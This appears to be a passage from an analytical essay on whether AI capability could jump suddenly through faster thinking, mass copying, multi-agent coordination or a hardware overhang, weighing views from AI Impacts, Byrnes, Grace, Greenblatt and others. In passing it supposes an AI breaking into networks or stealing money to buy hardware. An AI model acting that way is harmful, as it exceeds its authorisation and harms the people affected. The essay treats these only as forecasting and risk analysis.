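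| Share of the work that gets faster | Overall gain at 50 times the speed | Overall gain at ten million times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 48 | 1,000 |

When waiting takes up a tenth of a project's time, thinking 50 times faster gives 85% of the greatest possible speedup for the whole project. Most of the benefit in such work should therefore appear while machines are only moderately fast, which makes a late jump from speed alone less likely. The very large speed ratios in the hardware gap matter only for projects that involve almost no waiting.

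### Where the waiting is

*Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, attributes a version of this objection to the technology writer Kevin Kelly. He thinks faster thought would not speed up progress much, because progress would soon depend on slower processes.

Faster thinking would not shorten many of the delays in laboratory and medical research. The bacteria that cause tuberculosis divide about once a day, so a culture takes weeks to grow. A medical trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however quickly someone designs it and analyses the results.

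Long computations can hold up a fast thinker too. Patel and Singh estimate that training Meta's Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand B200 chips running at their full rated speed would take 32 days to do that much computation. The wait would feel like almost 900 years to an agent that thought 10,000 times faster than a person. A better algorithm can speed up a computation but not a bacterium, which is one reason AI research is a special case.

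Manufacturing also takes time. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency's finding that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits the speed of most AI chips, began in 2025 and will probably last until at least the end of 2027.

Waiting for human decisions could also limit what faster thinking adds. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. A shop assistant can react to a thief in seconds, but the company may take months to decide its policy on thieves. A faster AI would still have to wait for any committee whose approval it needed. Genewein and colleagues expect that tasks which still need people would become economic bottlenecks, though this would also increase the pressure to automate them.

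AI can also shift the bottleneck in research from one stage to another. If it makes hypotheses easier to produce but tests take as long as before, untested hypotheses will pile up.

For example, AI tools that save a scientist seven hours in a 40-hour week make the scientist about 1.2 times as fast, even if the tools write hundreds of times faster than people do. Amdahl's law gives this result when the tools do a little under a fifth of the work almost instantly.

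In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor points out that progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although human brains did not get any faster. So progress must depend on much besides the speed of thought, such as the number of people and how well they share what they know. This doesn't show that faster brains would have made no difference.

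### What extra thinking can save

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of the work stays the same. Those who expect a lot from speed reply that a fast thinker would change it by planning better, simulating more and running fewer experiments. Vinge argues that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which has to test each design in the real world, because they can imagine the consequences of an action and reject it without trying it. He expects machines that run such simulations much faster to bring about an equally great change.

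The reply fits easily into the formula. If better planning divides the waiting time by *r*, then

S = 1 / ((1 − *p*)/*r* + *p*/*s*)

A mind that thinks ten million times faster would finish the ten-week project ten times sooner. If it also cut the waiting to a quarter, it would finish 40 times sooner. Reducing the waiting helps far more here than any further increase in thinking speed.

Better planning can make research much faster, but only up to a point. Suppose one of 1,024 samples is contaminated and each test takes a week. Testing the samples one by one would take about ten years on average. A better planner would test a mixture of half the samples to learn which half contains the contaminated one, then keep halving the group in the same way, and would find it in ten weeks. With ten sets of equipment, an even better planner could choose ten mixtures in advance and test them all in the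 same week. But even the best planner couldn't get a test result in less than a week, or guarantee an answer with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests.

Simulation can replace an experiment only if we already know the relevant rules and can calculate their consequences with a reasonable amount of computation. That is true of board games and much of engineering, where designers can simulate thousands of wing shapes before building one. It is much less true of an untested drug, whose side effects depend on details of the human body that nobody has measured. Similarly, no theory of the time predicted the ceramic superconductor of 1987, so physicists had to make the material and test it. In fields like these, extra thought can help researchers choose the next experiment, but they still have to run it to learn the result.

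The reply applies best to work that has almost no physical part. In mathematics and much of software, a computer can both search for an answer and check it. Genewein and colleagues mention several recent achievements of this kind, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They also mention AI systems that look for new uses for existing drugs by comparing competing hypotheses. These systems can make the comparisons at machine speed, but doctors still have to test the chosen drug on patients.

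If speed causes a jump, the jump will most likely be in mathematics or software. The first system able to do a whole job in one of these fields without help might do it hundreds of times faster than a person from the start. However, weaker systems already write at that speed and do parts of the job, which should make the jump smaller.

Speed also helps in a contest with people, where slow human decisions no longer hold the AI back. An AI breaking into a computer network does not have to wait for the defenders to decide anything, and the longer they take to respond, the more it can do.

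## What copying and shared learning would add

A developer with spare chips can usually get more work out of extra copies of a model than out of extra speed.

Copying a finished model is quick, and most of the expense is in training it. According to *Train Once, Deploy Many*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. After training, the developer can use the same chips to run the model.

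### How many copies the training chips can run

Let *N* be the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* the number of tokens it trains on. Running the model takes about 2*N* FLOP per token, because each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains. Training takes about three times as much per token, or 6*ND* FLOP in total, because the computer also works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change.

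If training lasts *T* seconds, the chips perform 6*ND*/*T* FLOP per second. Once they switch to running the model, they can produce

tokens per second = (6*ND*/*T*) / (2*N*) = 3*D*/*T*

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 2.6 million tokens a second. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, so the same chips can then produce about 7.7 million tokens a second, enough for about 770,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. This estimate doesn't depend on the model's size, since a larger model needs proportionally more computation per token both to train and to run.

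Larger training runs allow more copies of the trained model. If a developer follows the recipe behind Chinchilla, a hundredfold increase in training computation means about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data. A cluster that finishes the larger run in the same 90 days could run ten times as many copies, even though each one is ten times as large.

Published estimates of the number of copies vary widely. In an interview quoted in *Counting AGIs*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each writing 10 words a second. Holden Karnofsky reached a far larger number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumed that the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run, so the computation that trained it could run about 300 million copies for a year.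 If each copy produces 10 tokens a second, his figures imply about 1,700 times as much training data as in the example above. The number of copies at launch depends heavily on how much training the first capable model needs for its size.

One copy also doesn't necessarily do the work of one person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work. Running around the clock, 770,000 copies would produce about 670 billion tokens a day, enough at GPT-5's rates to do the work of roughly 80,000 to 830,000 people.

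Epoch AI applied similar reasoning to all the chips that OpenAI used to run models in 2025, and estimated that they could support about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the model could already do.

### Why fewer copies would run in practice

The formula leaves out the input a model has to process before it generates any text. It also assumes that chips are as efficient at running models as at training them. Epoch AI modelled how fast the world's stock of Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could generate text if they all served a model like Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second. That fell to 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, which is closer to what an agent handles on a long software project. Epoch AI compared its estimates with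 111 real test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth.

Developers also want their chips for other work, such as training the next model. And they can choose to run fewer copies at higher speed. The 770,000 copies in the example would shrink to 7,700 if each ran at 1,000 tokens a second. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases the number of instances on the clusters that companies plan to have by about 2027.

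The biggest reduction may come from models that think for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if a developer makes a model more capable by letting it compute 100 times longer on each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* makes the same point with OpenAI's o3, which used about $3,000 of computing per task at its most expensive setting. The author became less worried that a newly trained model could have a huge effect at once through cheap copies.

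Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, objects that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. At those rates, a system that cost ten times a human wage would cost the same as a person within 11 to 17 months. High running costs would therefore not hold back mass copying for long, but they would make it more gradual, because buyers with the most valuable work would start first and others would follow as the price fell.

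### What copies can share

Copies of a model can start with the same memories as well as the same parameters. As a model reads a document, it builds up a working state, which the computer can store to avoid processing the text again. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6's parameters take up about 500 gigabytes, which would take a little over an hour to send over a gigabit link. Its working state after 8,500 tokens takes up about 280 megabytes, which would take about two seconds. A developer could have one copy read a case file and then start a thousand copies from its stored working state.

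Copies can also divide up a problem and pool what they find. In *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Lukas Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, describes an AI that splits into ten copies, follows ten lines of thought and then takes in all of them almost immediately, because models read much faster than they write.

Copies have to change their parameters to learn permanently from experience. Developers already combine parameter changes from many machines during training. Each machine runs the same model on different data and calculates how every parameter should change, and then the machines average these changes and apply the result. Copies at work could in principle do the same, or send logs of their work to a central training run. If a thousand copies each worked for a week, the next version could draw on about 19 years of experience.

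The parameters of most current models are fixed during use, so copies do not learn together in this way until the developer trains them again. Pooling also can't supply experience that nobody has had yet. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still lacks a senior colleague's judgement. He thinks closing that gap could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten the wait, but a thousand copies that start five-year projects today will still need five years to see the results.

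### Each model replaces a slightly worse one

AI Impacts thinks the argument that copying would cause a jump in AI capability rests on a confusion. In this argument, which it calls "deployment scaling", developers spend years building one advanced system, and soon afterwards there could be hundreds of thousands of them. But almost every product takes much less work to reproduce than to develop, and software is the extreme case, so if this difference caused discontinuities, we would see them with almost every product.

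AI Impacts argues that the ability to copy software does not make a sudden jump likely, because a new product usually replaces a slightly worse one that was already widespread. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but most of them already had one. Suppose that an old model can do 90 tasks a day, its successor can do 100, and a developer runs 770,000 copies of either. The daily total rises from 69 million tasks to 77 million. That is a lot of extra work, but it is the same 11% improvement as for a single copy, so it equals the same number of years of progress at the earlier rate.

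If the new model is far better than the old one, copying it makes the consequences much larger and much quicker to arrive. People might also switch much more hardware to running it. But the jump in the software's capability would have happened before anyone copied it.

A related argument, which AI Impacts calls "train versus test", compares the computing power needed to search for a good design, train a system of that design, and run it. If searching takes much more than training, and training much more than running, then whoever finds the right design will have enough hardware to run vast numbers of systems immediately. AI Impacts replies, much as before, that a search normally produces a long series of designs, each a little better than the last, so the hardware would already be running the previous one. The argument works only if the search suddenly produces a design far better than its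 predecessors. AI Impacts adds that it may have missed a stronger form of this argument.

### When a whole job becomes possible

The comparison with audio players depends on the old product doing the same job slightly less well. An AI model that can do only most of a job may be a different kind of product from one that can do all of it. If every copy regularly needs a person to step in, the number of available people limits how many copies are useful. Once a model can do the whole job, that limit disappears and all the copies become useful at once. Similarly, the first nonstop transatlantic flight became possible only once a plane had enough range to make the whole crossing.

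The number of copies a company can use can depend on how much supervision each one needs. Suppose a company has 1,000 supervisors and enough chips to run 770,000 copies, each working at about human pace. If each copy needs a person's attention for 10% of its working time, the supervisors can keep 10,000 copies busy, and the other 760,000 would sit idle. At 1% they can keep 100,000 busy, and at 0.13% they can manage them all. If a new model cut the requirement from 10% to zero in one step, the useful workforce would immediately become 77 times larger.

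If each new model instead halves the attention that a copy needs, the same increase takes six or seven models, or about three years with a new model every six months. Making the whole increase at once would be a discontinuity of about three years, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect a gradual change. People vary in skill, so "as good as a human" covers a wide range of ability. The advantage of machines over people also differs from task to task, so machines would overtake even one particular person at different times on different tasks. Partial automation can also save money. Epoch AI estimates that when GPT-5 can do a debugging task that takes an engineer an hour, it costs $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. At those prices, it is worth using a model that still needs some help.

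But people cannot always supply what a machine lacks. AI Impacts gives the example of a computer that reacts fast but can't drive safely. Nobody can combine its speed with a human driver's judgement, so its speed brings no benefit until it can drive by itself. The same is true of work that moves too fast for a person to follow, and of work where checking an answer takes as long as producing it. In such jobs, the number of useful copies could rise very steeply even if the models improved steadily.

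### Whether numbers can make up for ability

Weaker models might also do without human help if many of them together could do what one could not. Finnveden expects this to happen. He estimates that the world will be able to produce at least 23 million tokens a second from any model it can afford to train, or about 500,000 streams of 50 tokens a second. With that much output, AI systems could match a human research community while each token was still worth much less than a second of a researcher's thought. They would think at length, split tasks into small pieces and generate many solutions to choose from. He acknowledges that this assumes numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, people would do most of the work until AI systems finally "get it", and the systems would then overtake people by a huge margin.

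Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 experiments. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, four ways of organising a team and six sets of tasks. Each team had about the same total computing budget as the single agent. Five of the six sets gave these ranges, relative to one agent working alone:

| Tasks | Best team | Worst team |
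|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On the sixth set, command-line work, agents that did not communicate did 2% better than a single agent, while those with a coordinator did 19% worse. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team, so small differences in them mean little.

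The top and bottom rows differ because dividing the work helps more in financial analysis than in Minecraft. Financial analysts can read regulatory filings, news and market data separately and then combine what they find. A single agent can craft a wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and making the wall. The team of agents assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but the recipe took one search and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

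Coordination also added overhead of between 58% and 515% of a single agent's work, depending on how the team was organised. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could already do about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues report that mistakes grew 17-fold among agents that worked separately and about fourfold under a coordinator, but these two figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused. The number of failed tasks rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

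These experiments fixed the total computing budget, so they show whether dividing a given amount of computing among several agents improves results. A developer who has just finished training can give every copy a full budget, which should remove some of the losses, though a full budget would not have helped the agent checking the inventory.

Experiments with larger teams also found diminishing returns. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li and Gu (2026) built teams from copies of the same model, which passed work along in sequence. Performance did not rise steadily with the number of copies, and they attribute the losses to coordination, not just to the growing length of the text. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled a group from 10 agents to 20 in a setting where helping another agent cost nothing. Most models completed more tasks in total, but a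 measure of how efficiently they handled requests and submitted finished work fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 95.4% to 46.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

Better organisation can reduce coordination overhead. If every agent talks to every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible conversations, which is 45 for ten agents and nearly 300 billion for 770,000. If each coordinator instead handles ten others, six layers are enough to reach them all. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that restricting who talks to whom in broadly this way lets teams grow with less overhead. *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (2025) reports nearly proportional gains up to 500 agents, after which reaching agreement took up most of the time. The system's success rate fell from 95% with 10 agents to 84% with 1,000, and people sometimes had to step in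 to break a deadlock.

Identical copies have a further weakness, which is that they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, then averaging the answers of *n* copies is only as good as averaging those of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 770,000 copies are worth about ten independent advisers. Different instructions or source material may make copies less alike, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of identical models can gain from working together. They think that today's teams gain mostly from doing things in parallel, and much less from specialising as people do.

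Shared mistakes matter less when answers are easy to check, because one success is enough. If a model has one chance in a thousand of finding a proof on each attempt, it has a more than 99% chance of finding it in 5,000 independent attempts. If the proof needs an idea that the model can't produce, more attempts won't help.

Copies that do separate jobs don't have these coordination problems. A hundred thousand copies that each help a different customer don't need to talk to each other or agree on anything. Once a model could work alone, its use could expand almost immediately in customer service or routine programming, while a single large project would absorb new copies much more slowly. But work that is easy to divide between copies is usually also easy to divide between copies and people, so weaker models will probably have taken over much of it by then.

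## Unused hardware waiting for better software

If existing computers could run much more capable AI than anyone yet knows how to build, finding the right software could cause a sudden jump in capability. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, call this "computing overhang", though most writers now say "hardware overhang". In their example, computing power keeps getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. By the time someone finds them, there is an enormous amount of hardware to run them on. Copies of the AI could soon outnumber people, and each might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person.

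Computers have had large physical advantages over brains for decades, so those advantages alone can't explain why AI would jump at a particular moment. In an overhang, the jump happens when the software arrives, and it is large because plenty of hardware is already available to run it. This jump doesn't require the AI to improve itself or design a successor. Muehlhauser and Bostrom treat recursive self-improvement as a separate reason to expect a sudden transition.

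### Why a late discovery would be sharper

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examine a forecast, popular at the time, that human-level AI would arrive within about two decades of cheap computers as powerful as a brain. In his blog summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg points out that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, but AI had not improved as radically. He suggests that progress may depend on rare insights that have to come one after another. In that case, 10,000 researchers probably couldn't achieve as much in one year as 1,000 could in ten.

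If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as the hardware does. If software is the main obstacle, hardware will keep improving beyond what such an AI needs. By the time the first one is built, there will be enough computing power to run many copies, or much larger or faster versions. Sandberg concludes that human-level AI would bring a gradual take-off if it came early and a sharp one if it came late. He finds it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth take-off.

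Suppose a human-level AI would need all the computing power of today's largest project. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. If that growth continued and the software took another ten years to develop, the largest project could then run about a million copies of the AI.

Sandberg considered a late, sharp take-off especially dangerous because societies would be unprepared and developers would be tempted to cut corners on safety. He mentioned slowing chip progress as a possible precaution, but doubted that anyone would want to do it.

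### What an overhang requires

A hardware overhang produces a jump only under three conditions:

- There is far more hardware than the new software needs. Otherwise, as AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* explains, the first powerful AI will be expensive and therefore rare.
- The missing software arrives in one large step.
- Worse software could not make much use of the same hardware.

Unused hardware can produce a sudden jump only if the software arrives in a large step. Suppose the world's chips could run ten million human-level minds with ideal software, but the first working version needs 1,000 times more computing power. The chips could then run only 10,000 minds. If the software becomes twice as efficient every year, it will take ten years to reach ten million.

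Something like this happened in chess. The modern program Stockfish, running on a desktop processor from 1994, can play at about the level of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997. Desktop computers were therefore good enough for world-class chess years before anyone had the software. But programmers found the improvements gradually. The jump that AI Impacts identifies in the record of computer chess came in 2007 and equaled only a little over five years of earlier progress.

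### Grace's objection

Katja Grace doubts that developers would leave so much hardware unused. She argues in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* that extra hardware can partly make up for poor software. If hardware was cheap and useful, she would therefore expect developers to have already used a lot of it for their earlier, weaker systems.

Grace makes the same point about reading. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI with internet access could quickly learn a great deal. Grace asked why it would not already have read most of the internet while it was less intelligent. She turned out to be right, since developers trained language models on large parts of the internet while the models were still poor at reasoning.

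One reader replied that weaker systems might be unable to use such resources at all, perhaps because the right algorithm works very differently and achieves nothing until it is complete. But the same reader admitted that someone who expects a jump then has to explain why the software would improve so suddenly. An overhang can't explain that, though it can make the jump larger once the software has improved.

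Another possible reply is that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more hardware. This might matter a lot to a small team, but much less to a project that already has the budget of a government or large company.

The growth of spending supports Grace's view. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year for about a decade, or nearly 10,000-fold over ten years. They estimate that computing power per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, or only about 60-fold over ten years. So developers got most of their extra computing power by spending more, as Grace would expect if hardware reliably improves AI. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory that began in 2025 also suggests that little suitable hardware is idle.

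However, these figures reflect only the methods that developers already have. Their chips could be busy all day and still achieve far less than they would with a method nobody has discovered. The spending boom makes an overhang less likely for existing methods, but it also adds to the hardware that a radically better method could run on, which would make the jump from such a method larger.

### A millionfold gain at the current pace

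Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year from the combination of better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. They consider this conservative, and cite one estimate that algorithms alone improve sixfold a year rather than threefold.

At a tenfold yearly rate, a sudden millionfold gain equals six years of progress, and only a ten-billionfold gain would reach AI Impacts' ten-year line for a moderate discontinuity. But the answer depends on which trend we use:

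| Trend | Growth per year | Years of progress in a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | 34 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | 13 |
| Computation in the largest training runs | 4 times | 10 |
| Effective compute | 10 times | 6 |

An overhang starts with a sudden improvement in software, so it would show up most directly in algorithmic efficiency. A millionfold gain is a moderate discontinuity on that trend, equal to almost 13 years of progress at the past rate. It equals only six years of growth in effective compute, because effective compute has also grown through higher spending and better hardware.

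Estimates of algorithmic progress are also very uncertain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the computation needed to match an existing model falls. It forecasts about a 20-fold reduction over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A comment on the LessWrong version objects that the high estimates depend on a few inefficient models, including Grok 3, which later developers could easily match with much less computation. A millionfold gain would take about 20 years at the bottom of that interval and less than three at the top.

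The six-year figure doesn't show that a jump is unlikely or that people would have time to adapt to one. A government that needs three years to pass a law would have enough time if AI capability followed a trend that reached a dangerous level in six years, but not if it jumped to that level overnight.

Still, the measure is some guide to how surprised people should be. Anyone who believed the tenfold trend in late 2026 would already expect a millionfold gain by late 2032. A sudden jump of that size would bring forward a gain that people already had reason to plan for.

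The effect of the extra effective compute is harder to predict. Under the scaling law OpenAI measured in 2020, a millionfold increase in computation roughly halves a language model's prediction error. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether broader capabilities will grow exponentially along with effective compute, linearly, or at a rate in between.

### Byrnes's case for a brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of possible brain-like AI, argues that a radically better method exists. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He reasons that because people can do this, some algorithm must be able to. He expects researchers to find one that works more like the human brain, probably within 5 to 25 years.

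Byrnes bases his argument mainly on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm built from about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain must fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with the same brain design learned to farm, do science and build rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack and nobody yet understands.

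*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the computation a human brain uses is a good upper bound on what a human-level AI would need. It suggests that one gaming graphics card could be enough to train such an AI from scratch and run it at human speed. It estimates that the training would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4.

His figure is low but not absurd. Spread over 20 years of human learning, it implies that the brain performs about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for imitating the brain's signals. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵, 20 years of learning would take about 30 times as much computation, which would still be affordable. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimates that 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 in 2030.

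If Byrnes is right, the world already has far more hardware than the new method needs. He expects that when the first human-level AI appears, there will be enough chips for hundreds of millions of them. Owning a giant data centre would also matter much less, and he estimates that tens of thousands of groups or people could train a superintelligence.

#### Why he expects the last steps to be quick

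Even with a hardware overhang of this kind, AI capability would rise slowly if the new method took decades to perfect. Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first clearly impressive brain-like AI and superintelligence. He expects this to take no more than about two years, and possibly less than a week if a single training run is enough to get from one to the other.

He bases this partly on the difference between learning and imitation. Language models quickly acquire impressive skills by imitating human text. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with board games by playing against itself. Most of the research would go into making it understand anything useful. Once it could reach human-level understanding, a little more work and training should take it further. Nobody would pay much attention to brain-like AI until it could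 do something language models couldn't, because language models are already so useful.

Byrnes also answers the objection that people would already have found such a valuable method. He grants that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but gives examples of simple ideas that took a long time to find, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize.

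Byrnes also considers an objection he associates with Christiano. Developers could use larger systems, higher speed and more copies to make up for weaknesses elsewhere before AI reaches human level, so these advantages would not all arrive afterwards. Byrnes replies that something has to limit the rate of progress, so if these advantages are all easy to obtain, some other ingredient must be hard to obtain. For take-off to be gradual, AI without that ingredient would have to be impressive but stay below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. He can't think of such an ingredient.

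### Replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggests in the comments that the first brain-like systems might be inefficient, needing 1,000 times more computation than a person uses in a lifetime to match top experts. They would first become useful in large data centres, and researchers would gradually make them more efficient. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

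Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core would make development fast. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but making them as good as they are still took years of research. He expects developers to combine early versions of the new method with language models, which would produce useful systems sooner and smooth the transition.

He even questions the AlphaZero example. Judging by how its playing strength grew with training, he estimates that going from a skilled human level in Go to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI in general, he expects slower gains around the level of top experts. If AI improved at that slower rate all the way from skilled human to strongly superhuman, it would need nearly 40,000 times more computation, or four or five years of growth in effective compute at the current pace.

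Byrnes doubts that researchers could usefully add parts of a brain-like AI to language models, because he thinks the cortex is what matters and developers already know about the brain's other useful techniques. He also thinks that imitation could get in the way of real learning. For example, someone who automatically repeated a confusing remark would learn less than someone who could ask what it meant. Greenblatt answers that developers would only need some way to benefit from imitation data, even if the brain's own algorithm can't use it directly.

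Another commenter argues from evolution that progress would come in smaller steps. Evolution improves animals a little at a time, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of several innovations, each of which was useful when it appeared. If there are 20 of them, researchers might build an impressive system after finding some and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes replies that the system might look impressive only when nearly all of them are in place. A third commenter adds that researchers may not rediscover the innovations in the order they evolved. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of working machines, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

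The steam engine comparison is a good reply to the evolutionary argument, but it shows only that a sudden final step is possible. Greenblatt's point about efficiency seems harder to answer. Byrnes's argument requires the first working version to be efficient as well as intelligent, and new technologies are often inefficient at first. The human brain shows that an efficient design exists, but not that researchers will find it before designs that need more compute.

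The size of the jump also depends on how good language models are by then, because a brain-like AI would have to beat them. Byrnes predicted in 2025 that they would remain research tools, like search engines and programming software. That already looks too pessimistic. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements including a proof about when solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow break down, and the autonomous discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. As existing AI takes on more of the work that Byrnes reserves for brain-like AI, there is less room for brain-like AI to cause a sudden jump.

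Even so, Byrnes's estimate implies a very large gain in efficiency. If the largest training runs have grown fourfold a year since GPT-4's in 2022, they now use about 250 times as much computation as GPT-4's did. A method that matched today's best models with the amount of computation Byrnes estimates would need about 250,000 times less than they do. At a threefold improvement a year, that gain equals about 11 years of algorithmic progress, just enough for a moderate discontinuity.

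### Many small improvements or a few large ones

The history of language models offers some evidence on whether algorithms can improve so much in one step. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains to many small changes that add up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes a similar account from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who says that leading AI companies frequently find ways to make training about 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes twice as efficient, and occasionally ten times as efficient.

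Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reach a different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They start from an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much computation it needed to reach the same score. Most innovations made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer design, made the small model only 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain. Even with other innovations from the literature, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

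Comparisons of designs at different scales showed much larger gains. Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, a common design for language was the LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to the computing budgets of 2023 and account for a 3,360-fold gain. If every doubling counts equally, 88% of it came from the Transformer and from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest models had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also suggests that scale matters. It finds that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3,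 a Chinese model trained with unusually little computing power, work best at large scale.

Large steps in algorithms do happen, but their benefits can arrive gradually. When the Transformer was new, developers could not afford the huge training runs that made it most valuable. Its advantage over the LSTM grew as they bought more hardware, even without further changes to the algorithm. *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, puts the gain from the Transformer at almost two years of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold gain at 2017 budgets, which equals about four years of progress if algorithms improve threefold each year.

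The Transformer illustrates Shulman and Sandberg's argument on a small scale. If researchers had discovered it in 2023, after six more years of hardware growth, more of its benefit would have come at once. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to it at 2023 budgets, before Chinchilla's correction. A jump of that size would have equalled a little over five years of progress at the same rate.

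These figures may understate the jump, because the threefold rate already includes the Transformer's own contribution. In his 2026 essay, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla's correction, add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. At that rate, the Transformer's 77-fold gain would equal almost 17 years of progress. The same breakthrough is a larger discontinuity when progress between breakthroughs is slower.

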